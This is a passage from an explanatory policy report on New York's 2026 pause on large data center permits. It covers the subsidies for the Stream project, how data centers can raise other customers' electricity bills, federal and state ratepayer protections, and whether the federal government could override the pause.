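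The number of jobs hardly changed as the project and the tax relief grew. Data Center Dynamics' *Stream proposes large data center in Genesee County, New York* describes the first version, a $6.3 billion facility of about 250 megawatts. Heaney's *Data center deal wrong on so many levels* (2026) criticizes a later version.

| Date of proposal | Tax relief sought | Permanent jobs | Relief per job | Source |
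|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | $471.6 million | 122 | $3.9 million | Data Center Dynamics |
| February 2026 | $801 million | 125 | $6.4 million | Heaney |
| March 2026 | $1.46 billion | 125 | $11.7 million | Rivers |

Factories tend to do much better by this measure. New York spent $959 million on a factory in Buffalo for Elon Musk in exchange for 1,480 jobs, or about $650,000 per job. Reinvent Albany's *NY Taxpayers Spend $77M for One JP Morgan Data Center Job* (2026) puts the subsidy for Micron's planned chip factory near Syracuse at $736,000 per job. The title refers to an extreme case, the expansion of a JPMorganChase data center in Orangeburg, northwest of New York City.

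Subsidy per job is an incomplete measure, though, because it ignores construction work and whatever the company pays in other taxes. The Genesee County Economic Development Center, the public agency considering the relief, expected about $700 million in local revenue over 30 years:

- $285.8 million for the county, town and school district, mostly from annual payments that would start at $7 million and rise by 2 percent a year.
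- $270 million for the county in sales tax on the electricity Stream would use.
- $5 million for the town's fire district.
- $146 million in project fees for the agency itself, which said it would spend them on economic development.

Without the agency's fees, the total is about $561 million, much of which would arrive decades later. That is less than the local half of the tax relief, about $732 million. Supporters of the project would answer that local governments cannot collect sales tax on servers that nobody buys. They are right if Stream would go elsewhere without the relief, and then the $561 million is nearly all gain. The argument is a serious one for a rural county with few other offers on this scale.

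The state government has less to gain. It would give up $732 million of its own, although a county agency makes the decision. In return, it could expect about $9 million a year in sales tax on electricity, based on the even split between county and state in *Stream Data Center at STAMP offers 'generational revenue' for Genesee County* (Rivers, 2026). At that rate, recovering the money would take about 81 years. Income tax would shorten this only slightly, since the permanent payroll would be about $11 million a year.

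New York could improve these terms. In its outline for community investment, the state suggests a contribution of $1 million per megawatt, which would come to $500 million for Stream. Repealing the sales tax exemptions could save the state far more.

### Does a pause lose the money, delay it or move it?

If Stream waits and then builds, New York loses little. The company's annual payments and the tax on its electricity, together about $16 million a year, would start reaching local governments later, and construction workers would have to find other jobs in the meantime. If Stream builds in another state instead, New York loses the money and the jobs but keeps the power and water the data center would have used. The country as a whole would still get the jobs.

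So far, most of the evidence points to delay. Plug Power, a hydrogen company, agreed to sell Stream land at STAMP in a $142 million deal, which it updated the day before Hochul signed the order. According to WSHU's *Plug Power sells land to Stream Data Centers* (2026), the companies moved the final deadline to March 31, 2027, and Plug Power's chief executive said the sale had not stopped. Hydrogen Central reported that the extension was meant to leave time for New York's environmental reviews. According to Compute Forecast's *New York Banned Data Centers*, Stream was still pursuing the project on December 4, 2026.

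Stream was also buying land from Plug Power in Texas for up to $76.5 million. Stream is based in Dallas and arranged the two purchases together before the order was issued, so the Texas purchase is not evidence of a move out of New York. It could still give Stream somewhere else to build if New York took too long.

The order is at most partly responsible for the delay. In 2025, the county agency withdrew its approval of an earlier version of the project after the Tonawanda Seneca Nation sued and Stream asked for a larger one (BTPM NPR, 2025). In July 2026, the town's planning board still could not vote because the agency had not finished its environmental review, according to the Town of Alabama's *Planning Board Meeting Update* (2026).

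Other developers have stayed too. *Hochul's Permit Freeze Puts $1.5B Niagara Falls AI Campus on Hold* (Parlato, 2026) described a developer ready to have its answers on power, cost and noise tested. In Massena, near the Canadian border, the town board voted 3 to 2 in September to clear the way for a 635-megawatt data center, according to New York Almanack's *Officials Clear Path for Controversial Massena Data Center* (2026). The developer sought that vote, which suggests it still hopes to build in New York.

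One large proposal disappeared before the order. Treetop Development had planned a data center in East Fishkill, in the Hudson Valley, that would have been more than ten times the size of the largest in the state. By late June it was no longer in the interconnection queue, according to WAMC's *East Fishkill passes 3-year data center freeze* (2026). The town then adopted its own freeze.

As of early December 2026, no developer was clearly and publicly known to have moved a project out of New York because of the order. This is weak evidence that none had, since less than five months had passed and companies often keep their site searches secret. Beveridge & Diamond advised clients to consider whether to change the locations of their projects, and a company that had not yet announced a New York site could do so without telling anyone.

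## Who would pay for the electricity?

Unless regulators prevent it, households and other businesses can end up paying part of the cost of powering a data center. This has probably happened already in the mid-Atlantic states. In New York the worry is mostly about the future, because few large data centers have opened there. Trump relies mainly on data center companies' promises to pay these costs themselves, while Hochul relies on rules to make them pay, which New York had not yet written when she signed her order.

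### How a data center can raise other people's bills

A household's electricity bill covers the power itself and the equipment that delivers it, such as lines and substations. A large data center can raise the cost of both.

New York's utilities buy power in NYISO's wholesale markets. NYISO accepts offers from power plants, from cheapest to most expensive, until it has enough to meet demand. Every plant it accepts then receives roughly the price of the last offer. NYISO also holds capacity auctions, which work similarly but pay plants to be available when the grid needs them. When a data center adds to demand, NYISO has to accept more expensive offers, and the price rises for everyone.

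In an example with invented numbers, a region needs 10,000 megawatts of capacity at an auction price of $100,000 per megawatt, so customers pay $1 billion a year. A 500-megawatt data center then opens, and the cheapest offer to supply the extra capacity is $150,000 per megawatt. Every plant now receives that price. The data center pays its full share, $75 million, but everyone else pays $1.5 billion for the same capacity as before.

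A data center can pay for all the power it uses and still raise its neighbors' bills. Higher prices should attract new power plants and eventually bring prices down, but plants take years to build. To protect other customers in the meantime, somebody has to add roughly as much supply as the data center will use.

Delivery costs can also spread to other customers. A utility pays for new lines and substations, then recovers the money through rates that state regulators approve. Regulators can easily assign a data center the cost of a substation that serves nobody else. Upgrades farther away on the grid often serve many customers, so a utility may divide the cost among all of them even if the data center made the upgrades necessary.

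The worst case for ratepayers is a stranded asset, equipment whose intended customer leaves or never arrives. Suppose a utility spends $300 million on lines and a substation for one data center and plans to recover the money over 30 years, at $10 million a year. (These numbers are also invented, and they ignore interest and the utility's profit.) The company closes the data center after five years, and nobody else needs the equipment. If regulators let the utility recover the rest from its 500,000 other customers, what each of them owes depends on the terms the data center accepted:

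| Terms | Data center pays | Other customers pay | Cost per customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual charges, with no minimum term | $50 million | $250 million | $500 |
| Annual charges for at least 15 years | $150 million | $150 million | $300 |
| Full payment before construction | $300 million | Nothing | Nothing |

Regulators could make the utility's shareholders take the loss instead. But they usually let a utility recover spending that looked reasonable at the time, and a substation built for a company with a signed contract would probably qualify.

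### When a data center can lower bills

Much of a utility's grid spending stays the same no matter how much electricity its customers use. A data center that buys a lot of electricity can cover part of that fixed cost, leaving other customers less of it to pay.

Suppose a utility spends $1 billion a year on its grid and sells 20 million megawatt-hours, so it charges $50 per megawatt-hour to cover the cost. A data center then buys another 2 million. The charge falls to about $47.70 if serving the data center adds $50 million a year to the utility's costs, but rises to about $54.50 if it adds $200 million. In this invented example, other customers pay less as long as the data center adds less than $100 million a year.

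This makes data centers most attractive where the grid has spare capacity. They can also lower delivery charges while raising the price of power, so a household has to look at its total bill to know whether it is better off.

### What has happened to bills so far

The clearest evidence comes from PJM Interconnection, which runs the country's largest grid. PJM serves more than 67 million people in 13 states, according to CBS News' *Trump administration calls on tech companies to pay energy bill*. Its territory borders New York but does not include it.

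Monitoring Analytics, the independent monitor of PJM's markets, linked $6.3 billion of the costs of a recent capacity auction to data centers. Across four auctions, data centers accounted for nearly half of $63.6 billion in charges, according to *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs* (Howland, 2026), published in the trade publication Utility Dive. The data centers' share equals roughly $450 for each person in the region, but this overstates the cost to households because businesses, including data centers, pay some of it.

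PJM holds these auctions well before it needs the capacity, so prices depend on forecasts. In December 2025, it bought capacity for 2027–2028 and fell 5.2 percent short of its reliability requirement. This was its first such shortfall, according to *White House, Governors, and PJM Respond to Grid Capacity Shortfall* (Nasi and Wussow, 2026).

After the auction for 2028–2029, PJM planned to buy about 6,800 megawatts of extra capacity. Utilities then lowered their forecasts of demand from large users, and analysts at the investment bank Jefferies estimated that PJM might need as little as 630 megawatts (Howland, 2026, *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*). A shortfall is the gap between supply and forecast demand, both of which are much larger than the gap itself, so a modest change in the forecast can nearly eliminate it. Customers can therefore pay higher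 prices because of data centers that open late or never open.

There is much less evidence of this kind from New York. Only about 500 megawatts of large users had entered service there in a decade, so the state's data centers can account for little of the rise in bills that angered voters. NYISO observed noticeable cost increases after the state tightened pollution limits on "peakers", old plants that run mainly when demand is highest, and some shut down. The Regional Plan Association pointed to the state's dependence on imported fossil fuels, whose prices became more volatile because of the Iran war.

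Hochul's concern about future bills has more support. NYISO expects as much as 2,880 of the 12,670 megawatts in the interconnection queue to be in use by 2040. That is nearly seven times the state's spare summer capacity in 2026 and about 9 percent of its peak demand in 2025.

Parts of the state were short of reliable supply even without new data centers. NYISO found that New York City could fall below its reliability standards as early as the summer of 2026, and Long Island a year later. It concluded that some old peaker plants in the city had to stay open, although their owners wanted to retire them. Winters are also becoming riskier, because more homes use electric heat and gas-fired plants can run short of fuel when other homes need the gas. NYISO warned that the state may have to rely more on expensive power and emergency measures if large users arrive before new supply and grid upgrades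 are ready.

A pause in New York would not remove all of this risk. The state imports power from its neighbors, which NYISO expects to have less to spare. If a developer moved a data center from Genesee County to Pennsylvania, New Yorkers would avoid the risk of paying for its substation, but they could still pay more for imported power because the data center would compete for the same regional supply.

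### The federal government's pressure on PJM

In mid-January 2026, the Trump administration and the governors of the 13 states served by the grid operator PJM signed a statement of principles for PJM. The Department of Energy's *Building A More Reliable And Affordable Electricity Supply For Americans* (2026) set a goal of more than $15 billion in new power plants. It urged PJM to guarantee new plants' revenue for 15 years, limit payments to existing plants and make data centers pay for plants built for them. The National Governors Association's *Governors Collaborate to Ensure Regional Energy Affordability* also listed a special "backstop" auction for new capacity, which PJM was to hold by September.

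The limit on payments protects customers quickly, but it also makes building a power plant less profitable. The 15-year guarantee is meant to offset that. But if a data center closes after five years, somebody must still pay the power plant's owner for another ten, which is a version of the stranded asset problem.

The law blog Gravel2Gavel pointed out that the statement was not binding. PJM did extend its limit on capacity prices to cover mid-2028 to mid-2030, according to E&E News' *PJM extends electricity price cap for mid-Atlantic states*. The auction proved harder, largely because of disagreement over who would pay for it.

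PJM told federal regulators that its backstop auction plan would succeed only if states protected their retail customers from cost shifts (Howland, 2026, *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall*). PJM bills the companies that supply electricity, and state regulators usually decide how a utility divides its costs among customers. A federal decision to charge the right utility would do little to protect households if the utility could pass the charge on to them.

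The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates wholesale power sales, approved only part of the plan in late September because it was concerned about how PJM would allocate the costs. PJM postponed the auction, and FERC's chair called the situation a "mess" (Howland, 2026, *FERC chair slams PJM ‘mess’*). In October, PJM proposed new rules on cost allocation, the credit that electricity suppliers must have, and what they owe if they leave. *PJM Files Amended Reliability Backstop Proposal* (PJM Inside Lines, 2026) gave March 1, 2027, as the new target start date.

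### The Ratepayer Protection Pledge

Trump's main answer for the whole country is the Ratepayer Protection Pledge. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed it at the White House on March 4, 2026, according to the American Public Power Association.

On paper, the pledge addresses each way a data center can raise other people's bills. In Trump's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge Proclamation* (2026), the companies guarantee that their data centers will not increase what households pay for electricity. They promise to "build, bring, or buy" new power supplies to meet their needs, which should limit the effect on wholesale prices. They also promise to pay for all the new delivery equipment they require. To reduce the risk of stranded assets, they will negotiate separate rates with utilities and states and pay those rates "whether they use the electricity or not."

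The proclamation makes the pledge national policy but sets no penalty for breaking it and assigns no agency to check compliance. Power Magazine's *Hyperscalers Sign White House Pledge to Fund Data Center Power, Grid Upgrades* describes the agreement as non-regulatory. The pledge's terms also leave room for dispute. The American Public Power Association quotes a promise of "new or otherwise additive" supply, and a company might try to count an old plant that it paid to keep open.

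The pledge may still influence how regulators divide costs. The law firm Perkins Coie expects them to use it as a benchmark, even for companies that did not sign. A regulator could make the same terms binding on companies by writing them into a utility's rates.

It is also unclear how much the pledge would have helped New York. Stream, the developer in Genesee County, was not one of the seven companies that signed in March, though its undisclosed customer may have been one of them.

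### The Ratepayer Protection Act

Congress has tried to build on the pledge with the Ratepayer Protection Act, sponsored in the House by Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican, and Kathy Castor, a Florida Democrat. The House Committee on Energy and Commerce (2026) approved it 52 to 0 in July. The bill would require state regulators to consider a rate standard under which large electricity users pay the full extra cost of any power plants, lines and other upgrades they need, and provide financial guarantees to cover it.

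The committee's summary described large users as customers with a peak demand of at least 100 megawatts, twice the threshold in Hochul's order. The committee's leaders narrowed the bill to data centers shortly before the vote, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *House Panel Narrows Bill To Protect Ratepayers From Data Center Hikes*. Google and Microsoft had backed the bill.

The House passed the bill 417 to 3 in September. On September 30, it failed in the Senate on a procedural vote of 57 to 43, three short of the 60 it needed (Roll Call, *Voluntary ratepayer protection bill blocked in Senate again*, 2026). Four Democrats voted to take it up. As of early December, there was no known later vote on the bill.

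The bill would require states to start considering the standard within a year and finish within two, but not to adopt it. Chuck Schumer of New York, the Senate Democratic leader, called the bill "toothless" and said Democrats wanted a law requiring data centers to cover their own costs. John Thune, the Republican leader, accused Democrats of blocking a commonsense bill to deny Republicans a victory before the election.

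Schumer was right that the bill would require little, which also helps explain why almost everyone in the House could support it. Its practical effect might be small too. Analysts at ClearView Energy Partners said it would "largely reinforce" changes that states were already making (Howland, 2026, *House passes ratepayer protection bill to limit data center cost shifts*). New York was already considering how to charge large users, so the bill would have added little there.

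### New York's proposed protections

New York's interconnection process already generally charges developers instead of ratepayers for the upgrades their projects need, according to NYISO. For a large user, the local utility and the developer work out which upgrades are needed and who pays for them. Hochul's order could do more by addressing the cost of extra power supply and the risk that a customer disappears.

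The order's main proposal is the New York Grid Acceleration Fund. The Public Service Commission, which sets utility rates, could also adopt new charges and conditions for data centers. ISOC LIVE's *New York State E.O. 62* summarizes what the fund might require.

Data centers could be required to contribute to grid improvements upfront. In the example of the $300 million substation, if the company paid in full before construction, other customers would not have to cover the cost if it later left. The largest developers could also afford this. A $300 million charge would add about 1.5 percent to the $19.4 billion that Stream plans to spend in Genesee County.

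DPS could require long commitments instead of demanding all the money upfront. According to the law firm Cullen and Dykman, data centers might have to pay for a minimum amount of power, provide financial security and accept limits on their use when supply is tight.

The state also intends to follow the principle that "beneficiary pays", under which those who benefit from an upgrade share its cost. Cullen and Dykman describe the order as leaning toward "cost causer pays", which can divide the cost differently. If a utility builds a line for a data center and the line also makes power more reliable in a nearby town, a strict cost-causer rule would charge the data center for all of it, while a beneficiary rule could charge the town for part. Developers and consumer advocates are likely to disagree about how large the town's share should be.

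The order applies the beneficiary principle to supply as well as to lines, so DPS could try to make data centers pay for the extra capacity they need. This amount would be hard to calculate because DPS would have to estimate what the market price would have been without the data centers, and the forecasts in PJM's territory show how uncertain such estimates can be. The order required DPS to review how the owners of New York's transmission lines estimate the effects of large users on grid and supply costs, and to report within 90 days.

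The fund could also require data centers to take part in demand response, using less power when the grid is under strain. A data center that shut down during the few hottest hours of the year would use up little of the state's spare summer capacity. NYISO found that even modest flexibility helps but warned that many data centers may have little of it. A company can pause AI training more easily than payment processing.

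Data centers might also have to support new clean energy, which Davis Polk noted could include paying for power plants or batteries dedicated to their own operations. Like the federal pledge, such a rule would add supply to match the new demand, but money alone may not make that happen quickly. More than 100 clean energy projects, totaling more than 14,000 megawatts, have completed NYISO's interconnection process since 2019. Only 14 of them, totaling 4,561 megawatts, were under construction in 2026. Developers of the others faced problems with permits, financing and equipment.

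Finally, developers could pay into an insurance pool to cover stranded assets. If ten companies each contributed $25 million, the pool could cover the $250 million left over in the example, where a data center closed after five years. It could not cover two such closures at once, a serious limitation because a downturn in AI could lead several companies to leave together. Deposits tied to each project would protect ratepayers better, though they would cost developers more.

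These protections were only proposals when Hochul signed the order. Until the state adopts them, they bind data centers no more than the federal pledge does, but New York is withholding permits while it decides.

### Water

Trump's July post mentioned both water and power, but his proclamation on the pledge does not mention water. Many data centers cool their equipment by evaporating water. Other cooling systems use much less water but may need more electricity.

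Communities can face the same financial risks with water as with power. If a town enlarges its treatment plant for a data center that later closes, the remaining customers may have to pay off the debt. A data center's payments also cannot refill an aquifer during a drought.

Hochul's order cites the strain that large users could put on aquifers, rivers and public water systems, but it sets no new limit on water use while DEC reviews its withdrawal rules. The legislature's bill would require developers to tell residents how much water a project would use and how its wastewater would affect the area, according to DLA Piper.

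### Could New York have protected ratepayers without a pause?

NetChoice relied on the federal pledge to argue that other states protect ratepayers while construction continues. It could have made a stronger case by citing large-load tariffs, which are special rates and conditions for very large users, because a tariff, unlike the pledge, is binding once regulators approve it. Representative Bob Latta, an Ohio Republican, pointed out in the House committee's release that numerous states, including his own, already had such tariffs.

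Supporters of Hochul's approach can fairly reply that the companies' pledge does not bind them without rules. Six months after the companies signed it, nearly every House member voted for a bill to encourage binding state rules, which would have been unnecessary if the pledge were enough.

But this is an argument for rules, and New York could have written them without halting permits. Its proceeding on large electricity users had begun before Hochul signed the order and could have continued while DEC processed applications. Few projects were likely to be finished before the rules were, since NYISO listed only one of the 51 large projects in the queue in May as under construction. Regulators can also generally change rates for customers who are already connected.

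Hochul's best answer is that a new rate cannot recover money from a company that has already left. New York might have addressed this with a temporary tariff that required deposits and minimum payments while it worked on permanent rules. That would probably have given ratepayers much of the protection they needed from higher electricity bills without halting permits, but it would not have addressed the statewide review's other subjects, such as air quality, noise and water.

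## Can the federal government override the pause?

Trump cannot lift New York's pause by himself. His July post had no legal force, and no federal law lets a president issue the permits that DEC is withholding. Congress could pass a law to end the pause, but it failed twice in 2025 to limit the states' power to regulate AI. Without such a law, the administration can sue New York, threaten some of its federal funding or build on the little land it owns there.

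### Why a post or an executive order is not enough

Under the Constitution, valid federal law overrides state law where the two conflict, a principle called preemption. The federal law can be the Constitution itself, a treaty, an act of Congress or an agency regulation authorized by Congress. A Truth Social post is none of these, so Hochul had no legal duty to obey it.

An executive order has legal force mainly inside the federal government. A president uses it to tell agencies how to exercise powers that the Constitution or Congress has already granted. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not take over the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The military needed the steel, but no law gave Truman the power to seize the mills. If Trump declared New York's data centers vital to national security, he would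 still need a law that let him overrule DEC.

Federal officials also cannot order DEC's staff to process applications. In *New York v. United States* (1992), a dispute over radioactive waste, the Supreme Court held that Congress cannot force states to carry out a federal program. Congress therefore could not make DEC grant a permit, though it could forbid New York to enforce the permit requirement.

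### Who controls what

A large data center needs approval from several levels of government, and a refusal from any of them can stop it.

| Decision | Who makes it in New York | Federal role |
|---|---|---|
| Zoning and building permits | Towns, cities and counties | Usually none |
| Water withdrawals | DEC, under state law | Usually none |
| Permits for air pollution and wastewater | DEC, under state and federal law | The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) approves and oversees the state's programs |
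| Filling wetlands | The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers and DEC | The Corps decides, but needs the state's certification |
| Retail electricity rates | Public Service Commission | Usually none |
| Interstate transmission and wholesale power | NYISO and the utilities | FERC approves the rules and rates |

DEC issues many of its air and water permits under federal law, which might seem to give Trump his best chance of overriding the pause. The Department of Justice's *The United States' Motion for Intervention and Dismissal* (2026), a filing in a Mississippi lawsuit, describes how this works for air. EPA sets national air-quality standards, each state writes a plan to meet them, and EPA approves the plan. The state then issues permits and enforces the rules, but EPA can still step in.

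But Congress designed that power mainly to stop states from allowing too much pollution. The department's filing describes how EPA can penalize polluters and block the construction of facilities that break the rules. In 2004, the Supreme Court let EPA halt work at an Alaskan zinc mine because the state's permit was too lenient. In New York's case, the federal government objects that the state is too strict. The Clean Air Act lets states set stricter limits than EPA's on power plants, generators and other fixed sources of pollution, and the Clean Water Act has a similar provision.

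Federal deadlines offer a little more. For the largest new sources of air pollution, the Clean Air Act gives a state one year to grant or deny a completed application. An open-ended pause could break that rule, but the deadline would help few developers:

- Many data centers avoid this category of permit by agreeing to limit how many hours their backup generators run. A data center that burned gas on site for its main power supply would be more likely to need one.
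- The clock starts only when the application is complete, and the pause spares applications that DEC had declared complete before July 14.
- DEC could meet the deadline by refusing the permit.

If a state seriously neglects its operating permit program for air pollution, EPA can take over the program. That process takes about two years, probably longer than New York's pause. The developer would still need DEC's approval to draw large amounts of water, an approval EPA does not control.

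### FERC's rules on connecting large users

Federal authority is strongest over the grid. Under the Federal Power Act, FERC regulates interstate transmission and wholesale power sales, while states regulate retail sales, local power lines and the siting of power plants. FERC and the states can both regulate a large data center's power supply, because the data center usually buys power at retail but may connect directly to a high-voltage line that FERC regulates.

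In October 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright directed FERC to consider national rules for these connections. FERC's summary of the proposal generally defines large users as those demanding more than 20 megawatts, the same threshold the New York legislature's bill uses for its permit pause. Nearly 200 organizations and individuals commented, according to the energy research group RMI. The law firm White & Case reported that state regulators opposed the possible expansion of FERC's jurisdiction, although the Energy Department said it would leave retail sales and the siting of power plants to the states.

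FERC chose a more cautious approach. On June 18, 2026, less than four weeks before Hochul signed her order, it issued separate "show cause" orders requiring each of the six regional grid operators it regulates, including NYISO, to justify its existing rules or propose better ones. FERC's *Order Instituting Proceeding* (2026), the version for California's grid operator, suggests treating a large user as a new commercial or industrial customer at a single site.

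Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *FERC Directs Grid Operators to Reform Procedures for Large Loads* (2026) notes that the orders impose no single national tariff but give explicit guidance on what FERC expects. The firm contrasts them with FERC's 2023 rule on connecting power plants, which prescribed wording for operators to adopt and led to litigation. Because the proceedings are separate, NYISO can propose terms that suit New York, though FERC must still approve them.

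FERC also expressly declined to claim new jurisdiction over the connection of large users, according to White & Case. Its chair, Laura Swett, said the orders did not intrude on the states' authority to choose power plants or decide where projects connect. Commissioner Lindsay See said FERC's work should complement the states' work rather than displace it, Holland & Knight (2026) reported.

In a 2025 order, FERC called for new transmission services in PJM's territory for data centers that share a grid connection with a power plant, and asked for more evidence on what those services should cost. Energy Trends Watch's *FERC Issues Order Clarifying Data Center and Large Load Interconnection Procedures* points out that regulating large users still takes local, state and federal authorities. A developer that connects through an existing power plant may need fewer grid upgrades, but it is still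 subject to state environmental law.

FERC's work could therefore shorten one of the waits developers face in New York without affecting the pause. If NYISO finished studying a 500-megawatt data center in six months instead of two years, the developer would get the results sooner but would still need an air permit from DEC to run its backup generators.

### Faster federal permits

In July 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14318 to speed up federal permits for data centers. It covers AI data centers that need more than 100 megawatts, twice Hochul's threshold. According to the text reprinted on the site CustomsMobile, the order's aims extend to the infrastructure that powers data centers, including high-voltage transmission lines.

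The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Accelerates Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025) describes how projects can qualify for FAST-41, a program that coordinates federal reviews. Agencies agree on a timetable and publish it, so developers can see which agency is late. States can choose whether to take part.

Many data centers need few federal permits. The most likely one is an Army Corps of Engineers permit to fill wetlands. Under section 401 of the Clean Water Act, the Corps cannot issue that permit until New York's DEC certifies that the project will meet state water quality standards or gives up its right to object.

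A long pause could weaken New York's power here, because a state that fails to act on a certification request within a year loses its right to object. Kosek and Lee describe the pause as covering discretionary permits, approvals, licenses and any "similar form of permission", which probably includes these certifications. If DEC received a request in August 2026 and had not acted by September 2027, the Corps could go ahead without the state. DEC could prevent this by denying the request in time. Even if it missed the deadline, the developer would still need the state's other permits.

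### Building on federal land

The July 2025 order also directed the Departments of the Interior, Energy and Defense to authorize data centers on suitable federal land. The government could lease part of a military base or national laboratory to a company, probably without needing local zoning approval.

State environmental law is harder to avoid. In *California Coastal Commission v. Granite Rock* (1987), the Supreme Court held that a private company mining in a national forest could need a state environmental permit. The Court distinguished environmental limits from rules on how the land may be used, which federal law might preempt. A company would therefore probably need air and water permits from New York's Department of Environmental Conservation on most federal land. Some older military sites are "federal enclaves", where state law has less force, so the permits required would depend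 on the site.

Trump would have more legal options if the federal government owned the data center. Federal agencies generally have to follow state air pollution rules, but the Clean Air Act lets the president exempt many of an agency's own emission sources if the country's "paramount interest" requires it. The government could try to use this exemption for a military data center, but its argument would be much weaker for a commercial facility on government property.

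The federal government also has little land to offer in New York, where it owns less than 1 percent of the state. In 2025, the Energy Department listed Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island among 16 possible data center sites, but the first four it selected were in Idaho, Kentucky, South Carolina and Tennessee. A data center at Brookhaven would need electricity on Long Island, where NYISO already expects a shortage of reliable supply.

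### The December 2025 order on state AI laws

Trump's most direct attempt to restrain the states is Executive Order 14365, which he signed on December 11, 2025. In it, he calls for a "minimally burdensome" national policy on AI and complains that companies face "50 different regulatory regimes" (White House, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, 2025).

The order created an AI Litigation Task Force in the Justice Department, whose only job is to challenge state AI laws that conflict with this policy. The task force can argue that a law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, is preempted by existing federal regulations, or is otherwise unlawful. Courts decide whether those arguments succeed, and the order itself does not invalidate any state law.

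New York's pause is not an obvious target for the task force, because it regulates data centers by their power capacity, whether or not they are used for AI. The state laws that the December order describes in most detail concern what AI models produce or what their developers must disclose. But the order does not define "State AI law", so the task force could argue that the term covers a pause that mainly affects AI companies. The attorney general could also give the case to other lawyers in the department.

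#### Does the order concede Hochul's point?

One provision seems to leave data centers to the states. It directs two White House advisers to draft a bill that preempts conflicting state AI laws, but not to propose preempting "otherwise lawful" state laws on several subjects, including "AI compute and data center infrastructure, other than generally applicable permitting reforms".

Hochul's supporters can make a reasonable political argument from Trump's own order, which treated data centers as a subject on which states might keep their own laws. Seven months later, he demanded that New York reverse one of its decisions on that subject.

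The exception is a weak legal defense, though, because it limits only the bill that the advisers were to recommend, not the task force, the order's funding conditions or what Congress may pass. Even for the bill, it protects only laws that are "otherwise lawful", so it would not help New York if the administration considered the pause unconstitutional. New York also could not enforce the exception in court, because the order creates no rights enforceable against the federal government.

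The words about permitting reforms weaken the concession further. *Trump Signs Executive Order to Preempt State AI Laws* (Arroyo, 2025) lists data center infrastructure among the protected subjects without mentioning this qualification. On the most natural reading, the advisers could not single out state data center laws but could propose permitting changes that apply to many kinds of projects. A bill requiring states to decide every large industrial permit within a year, for example, could end New York's pause and still fit within the order, because it would also cover factories and power plants.

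The exception could even help the task force. It appears in a list of "State AI laws" that the proposed bill should leave alone, and data centers would not need an exception if laws about them could never be AI laws. A Justice Department lawyer could therefore argue that the task force may challenge Hochul's pause.

#### Could Trump withhold money?

The order also threatens some federal funding. It directed the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" state AI laws within 90 days. As far as federal law allowed, the department was also to make states with those laws ineligible for the Broadband Equity Access and Deployment money that remains after they pay for new internet connections. New York's whole allocation was about $665 million, so less than that is at risk.

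The Commerce Department's deadline for identifying conflicting state AI laws passed in March 2026, four months before Hochul signed her order. To use the broadband money against the pause, the department would have to add New York's order to its list after the deadline. Under another provision, every agency must consider attaching conditions to its discretionary grants, including a promise from the state not to enforce a conflicting AI law while it receives the money. That provision also covers laws that are not on the Commerce Department's list.

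The Constitution gives Congress control of federal spending, so an agency needs authority from Congress to make a grant conditional on ending the pause. Under *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), a condition must also be clear and related to the purpose of the grant. A rule about data centers has some connection to a broadband program, but almost none to a grant for school lunches. Hochul would still decide whether to end the pause, but the threat of losing a grant could influence her, especially since a lawsuit over the money might last longer than the pause.

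### Could a lawsuit end the pause?

If the administration sued New York, it would probably rely on the Commerce Clause, which gives Congress the power to regulate trade among the states. Courts have long held that the clause also prevents states from discriminating against that trade or burdening it too heavily, even when Congress has passed no law on the subject.

Discrimination would be hard to prove because Hochul's order applies equally to developers from New York and from other states. The order does exempt Empire AI, the state-backed research consortium, but in *United Haulers* (2007), a case about garbage processing in upstate New York, the Supreme Court gave governments room to favor public facilities.

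The administration could argue instead that the pause burdens the national market for computing, since a data center in Genesee County might serve customers in every state. It would then have to show that this burden was clearly excessive compared with the local benefits. New York would answer that it needs time to protect its electricity customers, water and air. Courts have also become less receptive to claims like the administration's. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, although most of the affected farms were in other states. New York's pause, by contrast, imposes no requirements on data centers outside the state.

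Trump's post could weaken the government's case. If companies can readily build in Alabama or Arizona, as he suggested, the pause moves business to other states but does little to restrict the national market.

Developers could sue too, perhaps by claiming that the state had taken their property without paying for it. They would have to overcome *Tahoe-Sierra* (2002), in which the Supreme Court held that a 32-month halt to building around Lake Tahoe did not automatically require compensation. But the Court also suggested that judges should be more skeptical of a halt that lasts longer than a year, so the developers' argument would be stronger if New York's review ran late.

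A developer might have a stronger case under state law, which sets deadlines for DEC to decide whether an application is complete and then to rule on it. A governor can direct an agency's work but cannot change a statute, so a developer could argue that Hochul had no power to suspend those deadlines. The legislature's bill would largely remove this argument by putting a pause into law.

No lawsuit against Executive Order 62 had attracted wide attention by early December 2026, although a developer could have filed one in a state court with little publicity. Many developers may prefer not to sue, because they will need DEC's cooperation when the pause ends and a lawsuit might not finish much sooner than the review.

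### The Justice Department's intervention near Memphis

The administration has already gone to court to protect an AI company's power supply. The company, xAI, makes the chatbot Grok and belongs to Elon Musk's SpaceX. It uses dozens of natural gas turbines in Southaven, Mississippi, just south of Memphis. *In boost to Musk, Justice Department seeks to dismiss air pollution lawsuit* (Daly and Condon, 2026) reported that the turbines power a $20 billion AI data center and stand near homes, schools and churches.

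In April 2026, the civil rights group NAACP sued xAI under the Clean Air Act, alleging that the turbines lacked the necessary permits and pollution controls. The case is a "citizen suit", which lets private groups enforce the law when regulators do not. The NAACP asked the court to stop the turbines until xAI obtained permits, and to impose penalties of $124,426 per day of violation. For a single violation lasting a year, xAI would owe the U.S. Treasury about $45 million.

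Mississippi's environmental regulator had decided that the turbines needed no permit. On June 15, the Justice Department asked to join the case and have it dismissed. This was the first time the United States had intervened in a citizen suit against a private defendant and argued that the court must dismiss it, according to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *A Legal Challenge with Major Implications for Citizen Suits*.

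#### The national security argument

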